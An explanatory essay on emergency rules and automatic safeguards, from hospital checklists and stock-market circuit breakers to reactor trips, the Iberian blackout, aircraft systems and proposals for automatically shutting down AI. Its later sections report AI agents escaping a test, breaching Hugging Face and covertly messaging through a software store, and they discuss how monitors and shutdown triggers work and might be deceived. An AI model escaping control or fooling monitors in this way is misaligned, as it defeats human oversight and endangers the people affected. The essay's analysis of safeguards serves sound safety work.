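The law professor Stephen Holmes saw two nurses follow a drilled rule when his daughter lay in a coma after a fall (Holmes 2009, *In Case of Emergency*). The nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One read out the blood type on the bag, and the other read out the type on her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and read out the types again. They knew that delay was dangerous, but they took the extra seconds because the wrong blood could also have killed her.

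Holmes argues that urgency is the main reason to follow rules in an emergency room, because the staff have so little time to think, though people usually cite urgency as a reason to let the person in charge improvise. People under pressure freeze, panic, or fixate on one danger and miss another. A rule spares them some decisions and lets them work together without discussing who does what. A team can also rehearse a rule and teach it to new members, which it cannot do with decisions a superior has yet to make.

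His numerical evidence is a surgeon's report that bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two thirds within three months of the introduction of a five-step checklist, which included washing one's hands. The checklist covers a routine procedure that staff perform many times, so we can't infer from this result how well a checklist would work in a crisis that happens once.

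Holmes was arguing against lawyers in George W. Bush's administration, and scholars such as Posner and Vermeule, who wanted the president to have wide discretion in fighting terrorism. They could reply that nurses face the same problems repeatedly, while a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon would be unprecedented. Holmes accepts that people facing a new threat should drop any rule that prevents an effective response, but he answers that a threat can be new without being urgent. The danger of nuclear terrorism will last for decades, which leaves time to consult and revise plans. For such threats he recommends rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery, instead of rules about exactly what to do.

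This answer does not cover threats that are both new and urgent, where there is no time for a second opinion and nobody has practised a suitable drill. The pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 came close to this in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines about 2,800 feet above New York. Their checklist for losing both engines was written for aircraft above 20,000 feet. They had three and a half minutes and completed about a third of the checklist. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit at once, although that step came much later in the list. The National Transportation Safety Board credited this with improving the outcome, and all 155 people survived the landing on the Hudson River.

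Letting everyone depart from a rule when they think it doesn't fit can cause more errors than it prevents, even though doing so worked for Sullenberger. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in unforeseen emergencies, which make up 5% of the total, and the right answer in all others. If people allowed to override it do so correctly in 80% of the unforeseen cases but wrongly in 10% of the ordinary ones, their error rate is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 10.5%, about twice the rate from always following the rule. The override reduces errors only if people misuse it in fewer than about 4.2% of ordinary cases. Experienced pilots may manage that, but a frightened teenage counsellor might not.

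### Why people drop a rule that was right

Even a rule that fits the emergency does no good if people abandon it when the time comes to apply it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government with good intentions might abandon a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses.

Suppose houses on a flood plain would be worth 10 to their owners, a flood would do 100 of damage to them, and a levee to prevent it would cost the public 50. If people believed that the government would never build a levee, nobody would build houses there, and society would neither gain nor lose. But once the houses are standing, the government will build the levee because it costs less than the flood damage. The owners can foresee this, so they build. They gain 10, the public pays 50, and society is 40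 worse off than if the government had been able to commit to not building a levee.

Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan beforehand stops being the best choice later, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed what they want. Even a benevolent decision-maker faces this problem, because once families live on the floodplain, building the levee is the kindest thing to do. A policy of refusing to pay ransoms has the same weakness. It discourages kidnapping only if kidnappers expect the government to keep refusing after a particular person has been taken hostage.

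People may abandon a rule because they find out that it was bad, or because they are unwilling to accept the consequences of following it. In both cases, they will probably say that circumstances have changed. We can tell the cases apart by asking whether the people who wrote the rule would have written it differently if they had known what their successors know now. If they expected exactly this situation and still wanted the rule kept, their successors are probably just unwilling to accept the consequences.

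Legislators can make a rule, such as a ban on building in a flood plain, harder to drop by putting it into law. An organisation can give enforcement to someone who does not bear the rule's burden, or require several months' notice before any change takes effect. These measures also protect bad rules, so it makes sense to test a rule before making it hard to change.

### Stock-market trading halts

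Financial exchanges have tested rules of this kind in real emergencies and kept records to the second. One such rule, the circuit breaker, stops trading when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. A halt gives traders time to check the news, look for buyers and find cash for payments due.

#### The flash crash

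On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell to about 9% below its previous close and then recovered most of the drop, within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company had begun selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. Its program set its selling rate by how much others were trading, regardless of price or time. As prices fell and traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

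The circuit breaker for the whole stock market did not stop trading, because its first threshold was a fall of 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have triggered a halt. At 2:45:28, a separate rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price steadied and soon began to rise, but many individual stocks kept falling for some minutes, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

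The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped, although one episode can't show what would have happened without it. The larger rule failed because it was designed for losses that built up over a day, and the crash took minutes.

The regulators then approved new market-wide thresholds, which took effect in 2013. The thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close.

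| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The index had fallen by more than 8% at its lowest point in the flash crash, so this rule would have stopped trading.

#### March 2020

The 7% threshold first came into use as COVID-19 spread, and it stopped trading four times in eight trading days.

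| Date | Trading stopped at | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold. In 2021 a working group of trading firms and the exchanges that run the system reported that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market, though the exchanges had some interest in that conclusion. The four halts lasted one hour in total. On three of the four days prices ended lower than when trading stopped, which is unsurprising because a halt could not reduce the pandemic's harm to health and business. Prices stopped falling only after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced a huge programme of support.

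#### China's four days

China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. After trading resumed from the first halt, the index fell the remaining two points in about six minutes. On 7 January the first halt came after about twelve minutes of trading, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after it reopened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls, but that some investors had sold early because they saw the index nearing a threshold, and that the rule's harm outweighed its benefit.

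The index rose by about 2% the next day, but on 11 January it fell by about 5% with no circuit breaker in force. That supports the regulator's view that something else was driving prices down.

The suspension looks more like learning than time inconsistency. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and Chinese share prices had often moved that much in a day during 2015. The people who wrote the rule would probably have chosen other numbers if they had known how the first week would go. They could have learned part of this beforehand by testing the rule on past prices, but that would not have shown how traders would react to it.

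#### Do traders rush to sell?

As prices fall towards the threshold for a trading halt, investors may rush to sell, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund must raise cash by the end of the day. It can sell a share now for 94, or wait and expect to get 95. If the market closes for the day before it sells, it will miss a payment and lose 10. If the probability of an early close is *q*, waiting is worth 95 − 10*q* on average, so the fund should sell at once if *q* is above 10%. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises *q* for everyone else. If the halt lasted only 15 minutes and cost the fund 0.5, waiting would be better for any *q*.

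In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a theoretical model to argue that a circuit breaker can make a market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

Evidence for a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2004), by Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz, found that trading on 27 October 1997 was consistent with a magnet effect before an earlier version of the American rule closed the market early. In Taiwan, where a share's price could move by at most 7% a day, *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), by David Cho and colleagues, found that prices sped up strongly as they neared the upper limit but only weakly near the lower one, the reverse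 of what panic selling would produce. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long closure. The American working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

Researchers have trouble measuring the effect because a market that has already fallen 6% is usually moving fast for other reasons. On 16 March 2020 the halt came about a second after the opening, so hardly anyone could have reacted to the threshold during normal trading. The results fit the example of the fund fairly well. A rush seems most likely when a nearby threshold would stop people from trading for a long time, as in China, and much less likely before a short pause.

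### What AI developers promise to do

Some AI companies have also published rules with triggers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies, in which a developer commits to particular safety measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. For example, a company might test whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If it can, the company must protect the model more strictly against theft and misuse before going further.

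The trigger is what a model can do in a test, so it may come well before any harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define at least one level of ability that no current model has reached. A company that follows it has to think about the next level before it has a valuable new model and a launch date. Under a framework published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in 2025, a model approaching a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop its development or release.

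#### A place in China's emergency system

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies for the first two phases. Developers would announce their tests, thresholds and safeguards in advance, then repeat the tests at set intervals as a warning system. The government would require both the policies and tests for catastrophic risks.

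The proposal would fill a gap in China's existing rules, which deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. It would also use an emergency system that officials already know. But Zhang and colleagues compare their measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and a country needs both. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a test may have weeks to add safeguards, but if its model has already escaped, it needs a plan it can carry out within hours.

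The tests are also a weaker trigger than a fall in a share index. Everyone can see the S&P 500, but a developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. A model could cross a threshold between two tests, or perform worse in a test than it would in use. Regulators could reduce these problems by having outsiders run some of the tests at times the developer does not choose.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

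In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough under its own policy, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told TIME the change was understandable but worrying. He feared that without a definite threshold for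 stopping development, the danger might grow gradually, without any single moment that alarmed people.

A simple example shows how a sincere company could end up here. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10% if two companies both press on, 9% if one pauses and 4% if both do. Each company considers its own pause as bad as three extra percentage points of risk. Pausing is therefore not worthwhile if its rival presses on, because it lowers the risk by only one point, but it is worthwhile if its rival pauses, because it lowers the risk by five. This makes a promise to pause whatever the rival does hard to keep, while keeping a promise to pause if the other does would be in both companies' interest when the time came.

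Anthropic's argument goes further, because it implies that a lone pause could increase the risk. That depends on how much safer the industry is with Anthropic at the front, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge impartially. Its new condition also depends on its own lead rather than on what its rivals have agreed to do. If several companies were close together, none would have a significant lead, so a policy like this would not stop any of them.

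The reversal was partly learning and partly time inconsistency. Anthropic had gained new experience with ambiguous tests, which is a good reason to rewrite a trigger. But it already had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to stop was always going to be hardest to keep when they were close behind. California now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

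#### OpenAI's pause by default

When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026, the staff had to find a reason to stop the test, and they didn't find one. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reversed the default for its most severe alerts, such as a model breaking through a critical security boundary. Its technical report sets out two separate limits of 30 minutes:

- Monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions should lead to a notification within 30 minutes after worrying activity comes to light. This is a goal.
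- Once the safety, security and research teams have been paged about a severe alert, they have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the relevant activity".

If each step took the full half hour, a model could continue for an hour. In the OpenAI report, people pause the work, and OpenAI was still working on a way to end a test if the people it paged did not respond. One press account said instead that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, and it mentioned only the 30 minutes for alerting staff.

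The new default would probably have made a difference in June, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The responders had traced the activity to agents using a software store as a message board and a route through the network. The alert was plainly not false, so under the new rule they should have paused the test. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. That would be plenty of time for a rule that takes an hour, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked the claim.

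If missing an escape is 200 times as bad as stopping a test overnight, a pause is justified once the chance of an escape exceeds about 0.5%. The difficulty is false alarms. If OpenAI monitored 10,000 runs a day and one in a thousand set off a severe alert by mistake, the teams would get ten false alerts a day and, at half an hour each, spend five hours on them. Tired people with a queue of alerts might start calling them false just to get the work moving again.

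In September a human reviewer acknowledged an alert about a model that had reached an outside chatbot, but the run didn't stop as expected and somebody had to shut it down about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have stopped. A rule can prevent this kind of confusion by stating that acknowledging an alert doesn't clear it, and that the clock keeps running until somebody records a decision.

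Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then paused training for the second time since the July intrusion. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company says it has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards required more time.

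These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay, even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that such a company would obey a rule fixed in advance, because OpenAI chose when to stop these broader activities and when to restart them. Its board committee can oversee the reviews, but nobody outside the company has to agree that it is ready to resume.

### Treaties drafted in advance

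Governments can also prepare rules together, but they usually find it hard to agree on binding ones before a crisis. Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, recommends that they at least draft agreements on AI beforehand. Diplomats would then have a text ready when a disaster changes political opinion.

Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate. A draft led by the United States had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. Chatham House thinks such a draft needs three things to be useful in a crisis:

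- Governments must already agree on its main obligations, its wording and, in general terms, how to enforce it.
- It must consist of parts that they can choose and adapt to fit the crisis that actually happens.
- Existing bodies must be ready to carry it out, so that nobody has to set up a new one first.

The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can be kept until governments are ready to adopt it, but it is a poor test of speed. It did not respond to a sudden disaster, and it took effect only in 2019, more than two years after its adoption. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is a better test. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, and governments used them as a basis for a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. They adopted it five months after the explosion and brought it into force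 a month later, which is very fast for a treaty but was far too late to help anyone near Chernobyl.

A draft treaty therefore mainly helps with the next disaster. For the current one, Chatham House suggests that governments prepare emergency powers, such as demanding data from companies quickly or temporarily restricting a system, that take effect automatically under defined conditions. It wants courts to limit these powers and the public to see how officials use them. International bodies could also agree in advance on "red lines" that, when crossed, start a procedure such as sharing reports of a threat, without waiting for governments to negotiate.

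Chatham House accepts that governments' use of either a draft or a binding commitment will depend on political will at the time. If a draft turns out to be unsuitable, governments can drop it without breaking a promise, but for the same reason it gives other countries little assurance. A government deciding whether to hold back its own AI companies needs to know what its rivals will do when the trigger arrives, and it can't learn that from an unsigned text.

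## Safeguards that act without a person

A rule fixed in advance still needs somebody to carry it out. In September 2026, an OpenAI reviewer saw an alert, but the model kept running for about two and a half hours. An automated safeguard acts without a person, as when a stock exchange's computers halt trading. It can act in a fraction of a second, but nobody checks whether the action makes sense in the circumstances.

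### How a nuclear reactor shuts itself down

A reactor stops producing power when control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into its core. Engineers call an emergency shutdown of this kind a trip. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how one common design does it:

1. Four separate sensors measure each important quantity, such as the reactor's power or the pressure of its cooling water.
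2. An electronic unit for each sensor compares the reading with a limit.
3. If two of the four sensors for the same quantity reach the limit, a circuit opens the breakers that supply electricity to the magnets holding up the rods.
4. The magnets let go and the rods fall into the core.

If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real problem and a 1% chance of reporting a false one, and their errors are independent, the voting rule makes a large difference.

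| Sensors that must reach the limit | Chance of missing a real problem | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Three sensors would work well, but the NRC's reason for a fourth is that technicians have to test the equipment while the reactor runs. With three, they put the sensor under test into its tripped state, so a false reading from either of the others would shut the reactor down. With four, they can bypass one, and a shutdown still takes trip signals from two of the remaining three. Plants keep only one bypass key for each type of trip, so that nobody can bypass two sensors at once.

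These figures depend on the errors being independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one mistake, such as a wrong calibration, blinds all four sensors, the chance of missing a real problem rises from 0.0004% to about 0.1%. A shared fault may also affect the breakers that carry out the shutdown. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the sensors correctly triggered a shutdown signal, but both breakers stuck, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. In plants of Salem's type, the signal now acts on two different coils in each breaker, and either coil can open it, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*.

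If the protection system loses all power, the reactor shuts down by design, because the magnets need current to hold the rods up. Losing just one of the system's four power supplies neither causes a shutdown nor prevents one.

A needless trip still costs money, puts stress on equipment and takes a large power station off the grid without notice. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million of sales a day, or about $2.4 million if it restarts after two days. Minson and colleagues put the cost of an emergency shutdown at more than $250 million, which would be about seven months of sales at that price and would make sense only if long inspections or repairs followed. Either sum is small compared with the cost of a reactor accident. Some needless trips have happened because technicians tripped one channel for a test when another had already failed,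 unnoticed, into its tripped state.

Automatic shutdown is reasonable for a nuclear reactor because three conditions hold. Engineers can measure the trigger, since pressure and power are physical quantities with known limits. They know a safe state to put the reactor in, because it is safer with its control rods inserted than running out of control, whatever caused the alarm. And operators can reverse the shutdown by raising the rods once they have found the fault.

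### When stopping is not enough

The second condition is only partly true even for a reactor, because a reactor that has shut down is safe only while something keeps cooling it. When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. But used fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, about 6 or 7% of full power at first and 1.5% after an hour. In Unit 1, the smallest of the three, even 1.5% was enough to boil away nearly 30 tonnes of water an hour. The tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems about 50 minutes after the earthquake, and all three cores melted.

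Other machines have no safe way to stop. A pilot can't switch off the engines over the Atlantic to investigate a warning light, and a hospital can't switch off a ventilator because its software has behaved oddly. A power grid has a similar problem, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If one power station disconnects to avoid damage, the others have to make up the lost supply.

### Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

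Shortly after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and found no single cause. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes it as Europe's first blackout from overvoltage, or voltage that is too high.

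The voltage on a line depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Under the Spanish rules of the time, many wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

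In the half hour before the blackout, operators controlled two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. They did this partly by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The events that followed took less than 90 seconds. The table combines times from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
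| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts rising, and large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
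| 12:33:21 | Protection equipment cuts the ordinary (alternating-current) lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

#### Why each disconnection made the next more likely

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the large plants' 500 MW reduction in the previous minute had removed only about 100 megavars of absorption. So one device, by protecting the equipment behind it, pushed the voltage up more than that reduction had.

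A made-up example shows how one wrong setting can disconnect every plant on a line. Six plants share a line at 434 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. Five of the plants are set to disconnect at 436, 438, 440, 442 and 444 kV, so they would stay connected at 434 kV. But somebody has wrongly set the sixth to disconnect at 434 kV. When it does, the voltage rises to 436 kV and the next plant disconnects, and this continues until all six are disconnected, even though the other five worked as their owners intended.

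Spain had little room for such mistakes. Its rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel found that some plants' protection was set to trip below the required limits, and that some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kV, so the excess voltage was presumably on the plants' own side of the transformer. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not monitor, also disconnected.

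The reasons for the Badajoz disconnections were still unknown when the panel published its first report in October 2025, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

#### A safeguard for a different emergency

As a last resort, both countries had a system that automatically disconnects some customers when there is too little generation and the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed but did not save the grid. It was designed for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers and pumps tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

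Operators could not have intervened in time either. They could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to connect them by hand. About 58% of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

The panel therefore recommended more automation, of a kind that corrects voltage problems while plants stay connected. It wants equipment to connect the coils automatically, and wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. Its simulations suggested that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It also wants grid operators to check every plant's protection settings.

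Albustami and Taha propose a program that would warn operators when one disconnection could set off others. In simulations that included a grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time the protection equipment takes to act. A real operator would have much less complete information than was available in the simulations. The program can allow for missing data by assuming a range of values, but with thousands of unknown settings it might issue so many warnings that operators began to ignore them.

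A single solar farm can usually reconnect soon after a needless disconnection. Restarting the whole grid took until 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and about 4 a.m. in Spain, where attempts to restart several regions on their own failed. Spain's four running nuclear reactors also shut down automatically and relied on diesel generators for cooling. Disconnecting was safe and easy to reverse for each plant, so an engineer who tested the plants one at a time could have approved every one, even though the combined effect on the grid was neither safe nor easy to reverse.

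### Three safeguards in aircraft

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of dropping the rods, so its safeguards need some other safe state, usually a simple manoeuvre.

#### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Shapiro describes in *Point of Recovery*, predicts a plane's path from its position and height and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and gives back control. It saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g during a training flight. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system then rolled the plane upright and made it climb.

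Its designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system waits until the last moment to intervene because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Repeatedly pulling them up would be dangerous in combat and would soon lead pilots to override the system.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they date from different years. A few of these pilots might have recovered without help. In one case, an instructor did not know at first whether the system or the student had pulled the plane up. According to Lockheed Martin, which helped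 develop the system, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. Still, flying an undamaged plane into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so even a partly effective system would save lives.

Before the Air Force adopted it, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The Air Force was slow to use the system, which already worked in the early 1990s. The programme had stopped because of an analysis of crash data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out how many hours pilots had flown, and that crashes of this kind were the main cause of death. The design lesson is that a safeguard should act only when the person can no longer do so in time, and should then hand control back.

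#### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some unusual manoeuvres. A program called MCAS countered this by moving the tail to push the nose down. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air triggered MCAS. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

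On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This went on until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault and, within seconds, switch off the motor that moves the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, the crew flying the same plane did switch it off, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew switched it off too, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand.

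If a sensor gave a badly false reading on one flight in 100,000, an airline making 1,000 flights a day would have one about every hundred days. If MCAS needed two sensors to agree and their faults were independent, both would be badly wrong on only one flight in 10 billion. MCAS would sometimes fail to act when it should, but pilots can fly the plane without it. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS also now acts only once per event, and never more strongly than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

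An automatic safeguard should default to whichever state is safer when its sensors fail or their readings are in doubt. For a reactor, that means shutting down, as its designers chose, and for MCAS it means doing nothing. MCAS also shows that no single sensor should be able to trigger a dangerous action.

#### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and part of his warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend.

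Seconds later, both planes' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS), which exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, issued instructions for the DHL crew to descend and the Russian crew to climb. The DHL pilots obeyed, but the Russian pilots followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The planes collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

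If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would almost certainly have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if neither plane had carried TCAS, because the DHL plane would have stayed level while the other descended. They collided because the crews had no shared rule about whether to obey TCAS or the controller. The Russian airline's manuals were unclear about this. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide 17 months earlier, but the international rules did not change until 2003. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Designers of such safeguards should decide in advance whether the person or the machine has priority, and tell everyone involved.

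### Shutting down AI systems automatically

The Next Web reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company said it was building monitoring systems with milder and stronger responses, and that it eventually aimed for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company told two members of Congress its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". At that point, people still decided whether to pause a model after an alert.

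The July intrusion lasted about three days, so replacing a decision that can take half an hour with one that takes seconds would have made little difference. The faster decision would matter much more if a model could do serious harm within minutes.

#### Can anyone measure the trigger?

A reactor's designers can specify what pressure is too high, but OpenAI has no comparable way to measure what it fears, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its monitors have to infer this from the model's reasoning and actions, and authorized security testing can look much like an attack.

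Some narrower triggers are nearly as measurable as pressure. A program can check whether a test environment that should have no contact with the internet has sent data out, or whether an agent has used a password that nobody gave it or started more copies of itself than its task allows. A company could leave these cases to an automatic switch and send ambiguous ones to people. The narrow triggers would miss harm done through permitted channels, though, such as an agent misusing a password it was given.

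Voting would reduce the number of tests stopped by false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a day and each of three monitors wrongly reports a severe problem in one test out of 1,000. If any one monitor could stop a test, there would be about 30 needless stops a day. If two had to report a problem and their errors were independent, there would be about one a month. But copies of the same AI model would share many mistakes, and if just a tenth of their false alarms were common to all three, there would be about one needless stop a day. One monitor that reads the model's reasoning and another that only counts network connections would be less likely to fail together. A reactor's protection sensors are separate from the sensors used to run it, and an AI developer could similarly keep its monitors separate from the model's own tools and records. These measures do not address the harder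 problem of a model that deliberately tries to deceive the monitors.

#### Is it safe to stop?

The answer depends on what the system is doing when it stops.

| Automatic action | If it was needless | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an internal test | Researchers lose some hours | Yes, by restarting from a saved point |
| Stop an agent halfway through paying salaries | Some employees are paid and others are not | Yes, after somebody checks every payment |
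| Shut down a model that many hospitals rely on | Staff everywhere lose its help at once | The service can return, but patients may already have come to harm |

An internal test is the natural place to begin because it meets the reactor's conditions well. Essential services are more like the Iberian grid. In *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that power, water and health services have to run continuously and tolerate little failure. A shared off switch would expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault, as they warn a shared AI supplier can.

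Backup suppliers might not be enough. Suppose three companies' models each handle 100 units of work and could each take on 20 more. If a safeguard shuts one down, the other two can absorb only 40 of its 100 units. Unless they reject the excess, they may slow down or fail as well, so shutting down one dangerous model could disable all three.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an organisation limits what the AI may do and which systems it can reach, requires human approval for some actions, and keeps a way to undo them. A safeguard can then do more than switch the AI on or off. It could first stop the model from starting new tasks or changing anything, while letting hospital staff read what it had already produced. Like a fighter that automatically pulls up, the system would go to a simple state, chosen beforehand by engineers, that keeps the service going. Regulators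 could refuse to allow AI in an essential service until the operator had defined such a state.

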